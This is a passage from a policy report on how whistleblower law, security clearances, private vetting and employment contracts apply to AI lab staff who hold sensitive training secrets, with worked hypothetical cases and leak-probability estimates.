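British law comes closer to what the open letter asked for. Under the Employment Rights Act 1996, a worker's disclosure can qualify if the worker reasonably believes that it is in the public interest and tends to show that someone's health or safety is likely to be in danger. The Act does not require a breach of the law or a minimum number of deaths. Section 43J voids any agreement, including the contracts of Google DeepMind's staff in London, to the extent that it would prevent a protected disclosure.

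The conditions are least strict when a worker tells the employer or a legal adviser. The act protects a report to a regulator if the government has listed that regulator for the subject and the worker reasonably believes the allegation is substantially true. The list includes the Health and Safety Executive and the data protection regulator, but Britain has no general regulator of frontier AI, so a researcher may struggle to find the right one. A disclosure to the press must be reasonable in all the circumstances and not made for personal gain. Usually the worker must also have raised the matter already, or have good reason to fear retaliation or the destruction of evidence, though the act relaxes this requirement for exceptionally serious matters.

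The European Union's 2019 Whistleblower Directive, which each member state has to write into national law, covers the widest group of people, including contractors, former staff, job applicants and suppliers' workers. Since August 2026 it has applied to breaches of the EU's AI Act, which requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. People who report a breach are not liable for breaking a duty of confidence if they had reasonable grounds to think the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach. They may go public if the authorities take no appropriate action in time, or if they reasonably believe there is an imminent danger to the public.

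The European Commission's AI Office, which oversees those models, has accepted anonymous reports online since November 2025. A researcher in San Francisco could send one, but would have to rely on American law for protection against being fired. The directive also covers only breaches of EU law, attempts to conceal them, and conduct that defeats the purpose of the rules.

### Federal bills

The United States has no single federal whistleblower law for private companies. The leading proposal is the Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced in May 2025 with five senators from both parties. It would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report a failure to respond to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. LawAI, a research institute on AI law, considers the lack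 of protection for such reports the most important gap the bill would fill. Sayidali and colleagues add that courts have applied the same standard to government employees for decades without requiring a catastrophe.

The bill would also protect people who report a security lapse that could let someone steal advanced AI technology. They could report to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, a member of Congress or a manager. Employees who won their cases would get their jobs back and twice their lost pay, and no contract or arbitration clause could take these rights away.

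Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) point out in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that the bill could still miss specialists contracted to test frontier models. This is probably because the bill defines an employer as whoever pays the person for the work. A tester paid by an outside evaluation firm would have no claim against the lab that got them removed from a project. The only breaches of law the bill covers are federal ones, so it would also not protect someone who reported a breach of SB 53 that posed no substantial danger.

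The bill went to the Senate's health and labour committee and had not moved by June 2026, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*. That month Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons offered nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. The Great American AI Act, a House discussion draft, also contains whistleblower protections but would override some state AI laws, according to Samp, Tobey and colleagues, in *US Federal*. A coalition letter published earlier by Transparency International U.S. (2025) supported Grassley's bill but opposed giving up state AI laws in exchange for federal whistleblower protections. Its signatories argued that whistleblowers would have fewer violations to report if Congress removed the state laws.

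In October 2026 three House members introduced another whistleblower bill, covering staff at companies that the Federal Trade Commission regulates (Office of Congresswoman Jan Schakowsky, *Schakowsky, Trahan, Kean Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect FTC Whistleblowers*, 2026). None of these proposals appears to have become law by early December, and any still pending when the current Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse.

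### A hidden test result

Suppose a large Californian lab releases a model and publishes a summary of its safety tests, in which it reports that the model gives no expert-level help with biological weapons. A researcher knows that the lab ran the test before the last stage of training, and that repeating it afterwards gave a dangerous result. The only proof is a training log, which shows what the last stage changed but also contains the training recipe, a valuable secret.

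The table shows whether each law would protect the researcher for giving the log to each of five possible recipients. The British and European rows assume a colleague who works there and has the same evidence.

| Law | Regulator | Lawyer | The lab's board | Journalist | New employer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, if the researcher does safety work | Yes: the Attorney General or a federal authority | Not listed | Probably | No | No |
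| Immunity in the Defend Trade Secrets Act | Yes, for a suspected violation of law | Yes, on the same condition | Not needed, since the lab owns the secret | No | No |
| SEC Rule 21F-17 | Only the SEC, about securities law | No | No | No | No |
| UK Employment Rights Act | Yes, if listed for the subject | Yes, for legal advice | Yes | Under strict conditions | Very unlikely |
| EU directive | Yes | Not a reporting channel | Yes, through the internal channel | If official reporting fails or danger is imminent | No |
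| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) | Yes, and members of Congress | Not listed | Yes | No | No |

The Californian researcher's legal position depends largely on whether the lab has broken a law. SB 53 requires a large developer to summarise the results of its catastrophic-risk tests when it releases a model, and forbids materially misleading statements about such risks. Hiding the second test therefore looks like a violation, so the trade secret immunity should apply. If the lab had not released the model and had said nothing about it, there might be no violation to report. SB 53 would still let a safety tester tell the Attorney General about the danger, but the tester could not count on immunity for disclosing the recipe.

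A researcher who works on training, and so falls outside SB 53's definition, would have less protection. Section 1102.5 protects a report of the violation, but it exempts employers who act against staff for breaching trade secret confidentiality. The federal immunity would probably defeat a trade secret suit, but it does not clearly stop the lab from firing the researcher for handing over the log.

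Talking to a lawyer first is an easy way for the researcher to lower the risk. The lawyer can check whether the evidence meets the legal standards and write a report that leaves out the recipe. The Attorney General can open an inquiry without the recipe if he knows the date of the second test and which file records it, because his office can then demand that file from the lab.

Reporting to the board makes sense if the directors do not already know, though it could give managers time to prepare a defence. If the Californian researcher went to a journalist, they could be sued over the training secret and dismissed, even if the story were true. They could reduce the legal risk by describing the test result without the log, but an NDA that covers unpublished test results might still apply.

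A new employer is the one recipient to whom none of these laws realistically protects disclosure. It is also the worst recipient for proliferation because, unlike the Attorney General, it has the chips and staff to use the training recipe. A researcher who wants to make the new lab safer can still recommend repeating dangerous-capability tests after the last stage of training, since that is ordinary professional advice and reveals nothing about how the old lab trained its model.

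### Whether official channels leak

Every official who receives a report is another person who could lose or misuse it. John Villasenor raised this objection in Congress to a government database of labs' security arrangements. It has some weight for SB 53 too, because employees' reports go to California's Attorney General, whose Department of Justice accidentally exposed personal details of about 192,000 applicants for concealed-carry gun permits in June 2022. SB 53 also lets the Attorney General pass the reports to the legislature, the governor and the federal government. He must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets and security before doing so, but he does not need the lab's consent.

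The laws contain some safeguards, but these depend on officials following them and will not stop spies. SB 53 keeps employees' reports out of public records requests and removes trade secrets from the yearly summary. The EU directive forbids authorities from using or disclosing trade secrets beyond what they need to follow up a report.

The risk also has to be compared with the risk of having no reporting channel. A researcher who cannot safely go to an official may say nothing, or may go to a journalist, who has no legal duty to keep the training details secret. As Toner pointed out, spies can also attack the labs' own systems, so one more copy in a prosecutor's office adds fairly little danger, provided that few reports contain recipes. Most would not need them, because a page or two is usually enough to explain that a lab cut its tests short or left its weights badly guarded.

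An accurate description of a security hole is an exception, because it could help a thief until the hole is fixed. A set of prompts that makes a model explain how to produce a nerve agent is another. To handle such material, the Attorney General's office would need secure storage and a few staff with the technical knowledge, neither of which SB 53 requires. Until the office has both, it is safer to report that the material exists and leave it at the lab for an investigator to collect securely.

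## Security clearances and the vetting of AI lab staff

Security clearances cover only classified information, and most of what a frontier lab wants to protect is not classified. Since 2025, a group that includes security staff from the labs has been designing a private version of the clearance system.

### How a US clearance works

The US government classifies information as Confidential, Secret or Top Secret, depending on how much its disclosure could harm national security. According to RAND, a policy research organisation, a person can apply for a clearance only if a federal agency sponsors them and their official duties require access to classified information. A company's employees can qualify through its classified contracts, but the company must first get its own government approval, called a facility clearance. With rare exceptions, only US citizens can hold a clearance.

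The applicant fills in a form, the SF-86, which asks about homes and jobs over the past ten years, as well as relatives and contacts abroad, foreign travel, debts, drug use and criminal record. Lying on it is a federal crime. Investigators compare the answers with government and commercial records. For higher clearances, they also interview the applicant and people who know them.

Officials then weigh the findings against thirteen guidelines from the Director of National Intelligence, who is in charge of clearance policy as the government's Security Executive Agent (ODNI, *Federal Personnel Vetting Management Standards*, 2024). The guidelines include allegiance, foreign influence, money problems, alcohol, past handling of protected information and outside activities. Having relatives in China does not automatically disqualify an applicant. Officials consider how close the ties are and whether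 a foreign government could exploit them, but they must resolve any remaining doubt against the applicant. Linwei Ding's undisclosed posts at Chinese companies would have counted against him under several guidelines.

The government used to reinvestigate people with Top Secret clearances every five years and those with Secret clearances every ten. It now relies mainly on continuous vetting, in which computers regularly check criminal, financial and travel records and alert officials to anything new, such as an arrest or a large debt.

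A clearance makes someone eligible to see secrets up to a certain level, but they must also need the information for their work, a requirement known as need-to-know. An engineer cleared for a Top Secret radar project cannot read Top Secret files about submarines. Aschenbrenner applied the same principle to AI when he suggested that only a few dozen people at a lab should know how to implement a breakthrough.

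Before seeing anything classified, a clearance holder signs a nondisclosure agreement, the SF-312, which lasts for life. An ordinary employer has to sue a former employee who breaks an NDA, but the government can also prosecute. Disclosing national defence information without authority can lead to ten years in prison for each offence.

The agreement does not restrict the person's next job. An engineer can leave one defence company for its main rival, and the new employer can usually reactivate the clearance within two years without a full new investigation. Defence companies pay extra for people who already have clearances, so the system may even encourage them to move.

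Former intelligence staff have taken their skills to foreign governments. Three Americans with intelligence and military backgrounds went to work for a company in the United Arab Emirates that hacked phones and computers for the Emirati government. In 2021 they agreed to pay $1.68 million to settle charges under export-control and hacking laws. The following year Congress barred former intelligence staff in certain posts from doing security work for foreign governments for 30 months, and it later made the ban permanent for countries such as China and Russia. The clearance itself would not have imposed these restrictions, which come from a separate statute.

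### Restricted Data

Nuclear secrets have stricter rules. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 defines Restricted Data as all data about the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (mainly plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy, unless the government has removed the data from the category. Lawyers call this data "born secret" because no official has to decide that a particular document is secret. On the government's reading, even a bomb design that a private citizen works out at home is Restricted Data. Someone who discloses Restricted Data intending to injure the United States or help a foreign country can go to prison for life.

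In 1979, the government sued to stop *The Progressive* magazine from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Its author, Howard Morland, had no clearance and had pieced the design together from public sources and interviews. A federal judge in Wisconsin blocked publication in March, but the government dropped the case in September after others published similar information. No higher court has decided whether the government can constitutionally suppress a design that someone worked out independently.

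US nuclear law also bars anyone from directly or indirectly taking part in producing special nuclear material outside the United States without the Energy Department's permission. Allen Ho, an American engineer, received a two-year sentence in 2017 for recruiting US-based experts to help a Chinese state-owned nuclear company. The offence was giving the help without permission, so prosecutors did not have to prove that anyone had revealed a classified document or broken a contract. Of the rules in this section, this one comes closest to controlling know-how itself.

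Congress has not passed an equivalent for AI. If a model explained how to build a nuclear weapon, its answer could be Restricted Data, but the method its developer used to train it would not be. A "born secret" rule for training methods would be much harder to justify than the nuclear one, because researchers have published thousands of papers on training, a large commercial industry depends on it, and the same methods produce both harmless and dangerous models. A rule like the one Ho broke might be easier to write, because it could cover help to particular foreign developers without making general knowledge of AI secret.

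### Publishing after leaving

People who had access to especially sensitive intelligence usually agree to submit anything they write about their work to the government before publishing it, even after they leave. Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, published a book in 1977 about the fall of Saigon without submitting it. The government conceded for the purposes of the case that the book contained no classified information. In Snepp v. United States (1980), the Supreme Court still made him give up everything he had earned from it, because he had broken his promise to let the agency review his writing before publication.

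In 2020, the government won a judgment of more than $5.2 million against Edward Snowden on the same principle, mainly for earnings from his memoir and speeches. Five former officials challenged the review system as too vague and too slow. A federal appeals court upheld it in 2021, and the Supreme Court declined to hear their case.

Prepublication review can protect a secret better than an NDA, because a reviewer may catch an accidental disclosure before publication, while employers usually enforce NDAs after the information is out. But review also delays work that reveals no secrets, and it lets an agency object to passages that merely embarrass it. A lab with a similar system could delay a departing safety researcher's comments on a new model until the public had lost interest.

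### Reporting wrongdoing with a clearance

Someone with a clearance cannot take classified evidence to a journalist or to California's Attorney General. The Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998 lets employees and contractors of the intelligence agencies report an "urgent concern", such as a serious abuse or breach of the law, to an inspector general, the official who investigates an agency from within. The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether the report is credible and then sends it to the head of the agency, who has seven more days to forward it to Congress's intelligence committees.

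The process can stall at the last step, when the complaint should go to Congress. In August 2019 an intelligence officer reported President Trump's phone call with Ukraine's president, and the inspector general found the complaint credible and urgent. The acting Director of National Intelligence did not send it to Congress within the required seven days. The committees received it in late September, after the dispute had become public.

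A 2012 presidential directive and later statutes forbid officials from taking away an employee's clearance in retaliation for a protected report. An employee who believes this has happened can complain to the agency and then ask a panel of three inspectors general to review the case. The panel recommends a remedy, but the agency's head decides whether to provide it. The employee normally cannot sue, whereas SB 53 lets lab staff sue.

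Classifying lab secrets could weaken the whistleblower protection AI researchers have now. A tester who found that a model could help build a weapon may currently tell the lab's board, a lawyer or California's Attorney General. If the government classified the test result, the tester could share it only with people who had a clearance and a need to know, which might exclude all three. The immunity in the Defend Trade Secrets Act would not help, because it covers liability under trade secret law, not under the laws on classified information.

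### Losing a clearance

The Navy refused a security clearance to Thomas Egan, a labourer at a submarine base in Washington State, because of his criminal record and past drinking. It then dismissed him because his job required one. In Department of the Navy v. Egan (1988), the Supreme Court held that the board that hears appeals from federal employees could not review whether the Navy had been right to refuse the clearance. The board could check only whether the Navy had followed the required procedures and whether the job required a clearance. The court reasoned that nobody has a right to a clearance and that the executive branch should judge who is trustworthy.

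Agencies that deny or revoke a clearance normally give the person written reasons and a chance to reply, and contractors can usually ask for a hearing. Courts will still hear some claims that an agency has violated the Constitution. In March 2025 President Trump revoked the clearances of several critics and opponents, including Mark Zaid, a lawyer who had represented the 2019 whistleblower. In December 2025 a federal judge ordered the government to restore Zaid's clearance, ruling that it had probably punished him for representing his clients and denied him a fair process. The government appealed.

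### Why lab secrets fall outside the system

Under the executive order that governs classification, officials may classify information only if the government owns or controls it, or if someone produced it for the government. A training method that a lab develops with its own money normally meets none of these conditions. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government keep a private invention secret, but only after the inventor applies for a patent, so a lab can avoid this by not applying.

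Some lab employees need clearances because their companies supply models to the military and intelligence agencies. The clearance covers what those employees learn from the government, but not the company's own training methods, unless the government pays for the work or otherwise takes control of it.

Training secrets would be hard to protect even inside such a system. As RAND points out, a lab can keep weights on a few secure servers but cannot confine what its staff know in the same way. Need-to-know rules can reduce the number of people who know each secret, but researchers often make progress by comparing notes across projects, so strict rules would slow the lab's research.

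### The SL5 Task Force's private clearance

In 2024 RAND defined five levels of security for AI labs. A lab at the highest, Security Level 5 (SL5), could plausibly withstand the most capable state attackers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes the SL5 Task Force as a project to let American labs reach that level soon after choosing to. In March 2026 the task force published a draft standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), written mainly with a lab close to automating its own AI research in mind. It describes attackers with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, years of time and budgets of up to $1 billion. The acknowledgements include security chiefs from OpenAI and Anthropic, who do not necessarily endorse every part.

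The draft would have a lab assign every job one of five sensitivity levels. At every level, employees complete a "Private SF-86", modelled on the government form, and the lab checks it against sources that a private company can lawfully use. The other requirements increase with the level:

| Sensitivity level | Checks and monitoring | What the employee agrees to |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Basic background checks, repeated every 18 months at level 1, with periodic criminal checks and account audits | A standard NDA and monitoring |
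| 3 | Deeper checks and closer monitoring | Also to report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs |
| 4 | Also interviews with the employee and with references | Also to report travel and to have a second person approve critical operations |
| 5 | Rescreening every 13 months and intensive monitoring of work on the most restricted systems | Also to follow special rules for custodians of model weights and restrictions after leaving |

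Some of these rules cover what Ding did. The limit on second jobs would have applied to his post at Rongshu, and he would have had to report months of travel to China if his job had been at level 4. But he had already promised Google not to do related outside work, and prosecutors said a colleague scanned his badge at the office while he was in China, so such rules work only if the lab checks what employees tell it.

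Thiergart and colleagues leave the details of the post-employment restrictions to a separate framework document. Any ban among them on joining a competitor would be void in California. A lab there could still require a departing custodian to return all materials, keep its secrets and report approaches from foreign governments. It could also end the person's access to weights some months before they leave and keep paying them, if they agree to stay for that period.

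The top level could also cover many more people than the word "custodian" suggests. Under the draft, model development and training take place on an isolated network whose terminals are all in a secure area. At least two level 5 staff must be in that area at all times, and anyone below level 5, including a level 4 researcher, would need a constant escort. A lab that followed this literally would have to place much of its research staff at level 5, with its post-employment restrictions, or employ many escorts.

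The draft describes private vetting as "inherently limited", and Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether it can ever be enough for SL5. Government investigators can search intelligence records, and some agencies require polygraph tests. Federal law forbids most private employers to use polygraphs for screening, and lying on a company's form is not in itself a federal crime. Tom Lyons, a former CIA officer who co-founded the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, said in *Written Testimony Before the Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026) that a technology company also cannot know whether a new employee draws a second salary from a programme linked to the Chinese military. No law requires the programme to disclose it.

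For these reasons, Thiergart and colleagues suggest that labs may need government involvement through classified contracts, shared information or new legislation. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposes a national programme that would include personnel security. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) interviewed and surveyed more than 20 leaders from industry, government and civil society. These leaders listed vetting for access to sensitive AI as a priority, but not among their top ten, which included a national strategy to deter theft and better sharing of information about threats.

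### Federal help and California's law on background reports

In early June 2026, a week before the export order against Anthropic, President Trump signed a memorandum on AI and national security, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It directed the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the Director of National Intelligence and the National Security Agency to develop partnerships with willing companies within 120 days. The partnerships "may include" help with personnel vetting, shared threat intelligence and joint security tests. The memorandum doesn't require agencies to offer vetting help or companies to accept it, and it creates no rights enforceable in court.

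Government help with vetting could be valuable because intelligence agencies know things about a person's foreign contacts that a lab cannot discover. It could also ease a problem with California's Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act, which applies when an employer pays an outside firm to report on someone's character, reputation or way of life. Just Security explains that the employer must disclose the nature and scope of the inquiry in writing, get written permission, and let the person ask for a copy of the report.

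These duties make sense for an ordinary job, since a mistaken report can make someone lose their livelihood. They fit badly with a search for spies, because a spy who received a copy of the report would learn what investigators know. Lyons told the Senate that the law can therefore stop companies from checking for foreign influence, according to Just Security. But the law mainly constrains routine screening, because it lifts the disclosure and consent rules when the employer is investigating suspected wrongdoing. A lab can also use its own investigators, although it must normally still give the person any public records the investigators collect.

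Just Security's article suggests that the government could keep the sensitive information and send the lab only a recommendation on access, or that Congress could override the procedural parts of state laws like California's for a few sensitive AI jobs. An applicant for a clearance can usually see the reasons for a refusal and reply to them. Under the first option, unless Congress or the agencies added safeguards, a researcher whom a lab excluded on a confidential recommendation might have neither the government's appeal process nor the copy that California law provides.

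No public report shows that any lab has received vetting help under the memorandum, although the deadline for developing partnerships passed on October 3. This is only weak evidence that none has, since agencies and companies would both have reasons to keep such help quiet. Congress does not appear to have overridden California's law. The Task Force has moved on to building mock SL5 data centres with frontier labs, according to MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. No lab appears to have announced adopting the five sensitivity levels.

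Labs' current practices are also mostly private. OpenAI has isolated sensitive information and added biometric checks at its offices, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats*. In April 2026 Senators Chuck Grassley and Jim Banks asked nine AI companies how they vet and monitor staff, how many people can access the model weights, and which jobs, if any, they close to Chinese nationals. The letter, in the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Senator Banks Raises Concerns Over Chinese Espionage Targeting U.S. Artificial Intelligence Sector* (2026), asked for answers by May 26, but none seem to have become public.

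### Delay and a smaller hiring pool

A Top Secret clearance took about eight months on average in early 2025. A researcher with offers from several labs would be unlikely to wait that long, and a lab could lose much of its lead while a key team stood idle. The delay may be shrinking. *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which handles most federal background investigations, uses AI to make "little tiny decisions" and then brings them to a human. Even with faster checks, officials would need time for difficult cases, which are likely to include researchers with families abroad.

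Requiring all frontier researchers to hold government clearances would exclude almost everyone who is not a US citizen, and much of the best AI talent in the United States comes from abroad. Private vetting can avoid this by assessing each person's conduct and ties. A lab that refused people because they were born in China would normally break federal law on national-origin discrimination. Thiergart and colleagues have not yet worked out equivalent checks for foreign citizens and overseas offices, which matters for Google DeepMind's staff in London.

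Vetting also wrongly excludes honest people. In 2003 the US National Research Council considered a hypothetical polygraph test of 10,000 employees, ten of them spies. A test sensitive enough to catch eight of the spies would also flag about 1,600 honest employees, so only about one in 200 people flagged would be a spy. At the same error rate, a check on 3,000 lab employees would wrongly flag about 480, while a check on the 100 with the most sensitive access would wrongly flag about 16.

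This is a strong reason to limit intensive vetting to a few jobs. Just Security's article recommends basic status checks for most staff, a review of foreign ties for those who test unreleased models for dangerous abilities, and the closest scrutiny for the few who can copy raw weights or disable safeguards. Putting most researchers at the top level would lose the benefit of limiting intensive vetting.

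Even thorough government vetting misses some spies. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the Manhattan Project, passed the design of the plutonium bomb to the Soviet Union after British security officials had repeatedly approved him. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, passed two polygraph tests while spying for Moscow. Private vetting files also create a new target for hackers. In 2015 the government announced that hackers had stolen background-investigation records on 21.5 million people, including many completed SF-86 forms. A foreign intelligence service that obtained a lab's private SF-86s would learn which researchers have debts, secrets or vulnerable relatives.

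### Less open research

Physicists in the United States began withholding papers on nuclear fission in 1940 to keep them from Germany. The Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that the papers had stopped, concluded that the Americans were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin in 1942 urging him to start a programme. Withholding research can therefore alert others that a subject is important, even if it hides the details.

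Secrecy also slows people who aren't trying to build weapons. Labs already publish less than they used to, and outside academics can check a safety claim only if they can see the evidence. The SL5 draft would make some safety work harder inside the labs too. Mechanistic interpretability, which studies how a model works internally, needs direct access to the weights. Under the draft, researchers could do it only in the most isolated part of the network, where they could not write and run code interactively. Someone would have to test and sign each program first. An experiment that now takes an afternoon might take days, although the restrictions would make the weights much harder to steal.

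### Power over dissenters

J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs, later advised the government against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. In 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission voted 4 to 1 to take away his clearance, citing his associations and character. The original charges against him had also included his opposition to the hydrogen bomb. He kept his job at a research institute in Princeton, but his influence on nuclear policy ended. The Energy Department cancelled the decision in 2022, 55 years after his death, finding the process flawed and unfair.

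A lab that controls access has a similar power over its staff. It can leave a critic's salary and title unchanged but remove the model access they need to work and to find evidence of danger. The SL5 draft calls for an insider threat programme that can suspend access when warning signs appear. The draft includes guidance from the US standards agency NIST that some insider crimes follow "ongoing patterns of disgruntled behavior and conflicts with coworkers". A researcher who keeps objecting that managers are cutting safety tests short could fit that description.

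Staff have more legal protection when a lab removes their access than when the government does. The Egan ruling does not apply to a company's own vetting, so a safety tester in California could argue under SB 53 that the lab had removed their access in retaliation, and a judge could examine the lab's reasons. If the job required a government clearance and the government had withdrawn it, the lab could give that as its reason, and the judge would probably have to accept it. Government clearances would do the most to keep spies out of the labs, but they would also make it harder for critics to challenge their exclusion. Congress could reduce this problem by giving AI staff a hearing before an independent panel with the power to restore access.

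## One departing researcher under each tool

Ruth, an invented researcher, works on post-training at a frontier lab. She can use the weights of its newest model, has a ten-page training recipe on her work laptop, and remembers a good deal that nobody has written down. She is about to resign. How much the five tools achieve depends on where she lives, where she goes next and whether she means to keep the lab's secrets.

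### What Ruth could take with her

A thief could use the weights sooner than the recipe, but the recipe may be worth more in the long run. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a study for RAND by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), points out that whoever acquires the recipe can apply it to every later model. Many post-training methods are also cheap, and a small team could use them to make a publicly available model more capable. Ruth's recipe could therefore help a group that could never train a frontier model itself.

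The weights are also the easiest of the three to hold back. Even the second-lowest of RAND's five security levels for weights requires a lab to keep them on servers and off laptops. If Ruth's lab does this, she loses access to the weights when it closes her account, and the law matters only if she has already copied them. The recipe is harder to contain because it exists as code, as a document and in her memory, so handing back her laptop removes only one copy.

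### From San Francisco to a rival across town

If Ruth works in San Francisco, her noncompete is void and she can start at a rival the day after she leaves. Her lab can offer to keep paying her for a few months, but she can refuse. A security clearance would cover only classified material, and her recipe isn't classified. The lab's remaining tools are trade secret law and her NDA.

Both tools protect the document well. If Ruth is honest, she returns it, and if she copies it instead, a judge could order her to give up the files within days, as one did with xAI's former engineer. Both tools also forbid her to recite the recipe from memory, but reciting it is much harder to detect.

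Neither tool covers Ruth's general skill, but she may not know where that skill ends and a secret begins. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that former employees often don't realise that something they know is a proprietary secret. If a new colleague asks Ruth why she prefers a certain setting, an honest answer could give away the result of an expensive experiment.

Because her rival already trains models of similar strength, such a leak would probably do little to spread dangerous capabilities.

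### From London to a rival

Suppose Ruth works in London instead, and her contract provides for six months of garden leave followed by a three-month noncompete. If she honours the contract, she joins the rival nine months later. By the earlier head-start calculation, that delay cuts the rival's expected gain from six months to 1.3 months for a fast-spreading method, but only from 18 months to 10.9 months for a slow-spreading one.

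If Ruth were dishonest and sent the recipe to the rival during her leave, her old lab could ask an English court for a springboard injunction once it found out. This type of injunction stops a rival from exploiting an unfair head start for as long as the advantage lasts.

### From either city to a lab abroad

If Ruth moves to Toronto, an Ontario judge might refuse to enforce her London noncompete, because Ontario bans most noncompetes, but still hear her old lab's claim that she misused confidential information. Canadian HR Reporter's *Open AI trades lawsuit puts spotlight on competitor hiring* (2026) quotes an employment lawyer's warning that the ban does not remove all the risk of hiring a rival's staff.

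Ruth's old lab would find it much harder to control a move to a country whose courts will not help it. If she were honest and worked in London, she would probably still serve out her leave to keep her pay and her reputation. If she worked in San Francisco, she could fly out the next day. Either way, the lab would have to rely mainly on her conscience to keep her from using what she remembers.

If she is dishonest, the lab and the police have to act before her flight. In Britain, the National Security Act 2023 makes it a crime, punishable by up to 14 years in prison, to disclose a trade secret without authority in order to benefit a foreign power. Like the American economic espionage offence, this crime requires a link to a foreign state, so it may not cover a sale to a private company.

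A clearance would have let the government examine her foreign ties before she saw anything sensitive, but it would not have covered her recipe. The five tools are therefore weakest against the move that could spread dangerous capabilities the most.

### The tools side by side

The table sets out how each tool would apply to Ruth.

| Tool | Knowledge covered | Duration | Where enforceable | Effect on warnings | Effect on innovation |
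|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noncompete | Everything she knows, but only by keeping her out of a rival | Usually 6 to 12 months; up to 4 years in Florida | England and most US states; not California or Ontario | She may speak, but leaving in protest costs her more | Fewer moves and fewer patents in US studies |
| Trade secret law | Weights, recipe and specific remembered methods | Until the secret is out | US, UK and many other countries; weak once she is in a country that will not cooperate | Some risk, with US immunity for confidential reports of suspected crimes | Small if owners claim only real secrets |
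| NDA | Whatever it validly names, including dangerous details with no market value | Often unlimited | Against Ruth herself, where she has assets | Can silence her about unpublished safety tests | Small if narrow; like a noncompete if broad |
| Garden leave | Everything she knows, as with a noncompete | Often 6 to 12 months at DeepMind | England and Florida; in California only while she agrees to stay | She still owes loyalty, but the law protects some reports | Her work stops, though her pay continues |
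| Security clearance | Classified information only | Lifelong duty of secrecy | Criminal courts, if police can arrest her | Only cleared people may see classified evidence | Slows research and excludes most foreign staff |

Only two of the tools, noncompetes and garden leave, limit the use of tacit know-how, and they do so by stopping Ruth's work altogether. They are also the hardest to use in California.

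### Fifty leavers

Many people leave a lab, and one leak may be enough to spread a secret. The calculation below is illustrative, because nobody has measured how often departing AI researchers pass on secrets. The closest figure may be the 4% of recruiters who forwarded résumés in the experiment by Cowgill and colleagues, but a résumé is a poor proxy for a training recipe.

If 50 people leave in a year and each independently has a 5% chance of passing on a particular secret, the chance that all of them keep quiet is about 8% (0.95^50), so the chance of at least one leak is about 92%. Stronger contracts that halved each person's risk to 2.5% would lower the chance of a leak only to about 72%.

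Halving the individual risk does delay the first leak. At 5%, the first person to leak is on average the twentieth to leave, which takes just under five months at this rate of departures. At 2.5%, it is the fortieth, which takes almost ten months. This delay is the contracts' main benefit, and its value depends on how quickly rivals would find the method anyway.

Reducing the number of people who know the secret helps more. If only five of the 50 leavers know it, the chance of a leak falls from 92% to 23%, even though each of the five still has a 5% chance of leaking it.

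Departures are rarely independent, as the run of senior exits from Google in the summer of 2026 suggests. The table compares independent leavers with two hypothetical patterns. In the first, people leave in ten teams of five, and either the whole team leaks or nobody on it does. In the second, the year is equally likely to be calm, with a 1% risk of a leak per leaver, or bitter, with a 9% risk.

| Pattern | Chance of at least one leak at an average risk of 5% | After halving every risk |
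|---|---|---|
| 50 independent leavers | 92% | 72% |
| Ten teams of five | 40% | 22% |
| A calm or a bitter year | 69% | 56% |

The expected number of people who leak is the same in every row, 2.5 before the halving and 1.25 after it. Clustering makes a leak less likely but larger. If the secret is a single sentence, clustering reduces the danger, because five people repeating it do no more harm than one. If the secret is a training system with tens of thousands of lines of code, clustering may increase the danger, because a whole team at the same rival could rebuild a system that one person remembers too little of to rebuild alone.

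The table also keeps the average risk at 5%, which may be too low. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) notes that frequent departures can unsettle the employees who remain. A rival may also recruit a whole team to get what the team knows.

A London lab can act against group departures that a San Francisco lab mostly has to accept. In Tullett Prebon v BGC (2010), the High Court in London kept a group of brokers from joining a rival that had set out to recruit them together. In AMN Healthcare v. Aya (2018), the California Court of Appeal refused to enforce a promise not to recruit former colleagues.

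### Know-how that spreads anyway

Gilad Abiri, a law professor, accepts in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) that NDAs and trade secret law may limit the disclosure of specific information, but argues that tacit expertise and general insights still spread as researchers change jobs. Abiri cites a survey in which a third of AI-skilled workers with one to five years' experience had changed jobs within a year. On a public ranking of chatbots, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. Abiri uses these figures to argue that a country should not give up safety rules for a lead that will not last.

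The figures show that leads shrink, but not that hiring is the cause. Abiri also lists falling computing costs, openly released models and stolen information among the causes. The gap has not closed since, and Epoch AI estimates it at about seven months.

A temporary delay can also be useful. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), which considers how countries could check compliance with an agreement to limit such research, estimates that if leading groups neither publish nor leak their methods, everyone else will have only what the open-source community knows, perhaps several months behind the frontier. Even a state that has stolen some secrets might keep them from spreading further.

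Several months help if someone uses them, for example to fix a security flaw or to prepare defences against a model that can find new ways to break into computers. If the leading labs use the time only to build stronger models, the public gains little. Abiri's objection is strongest for general know-how that moves between similar labs and weakest for weights, which nobody can memorise.

### Secrets with a private owner

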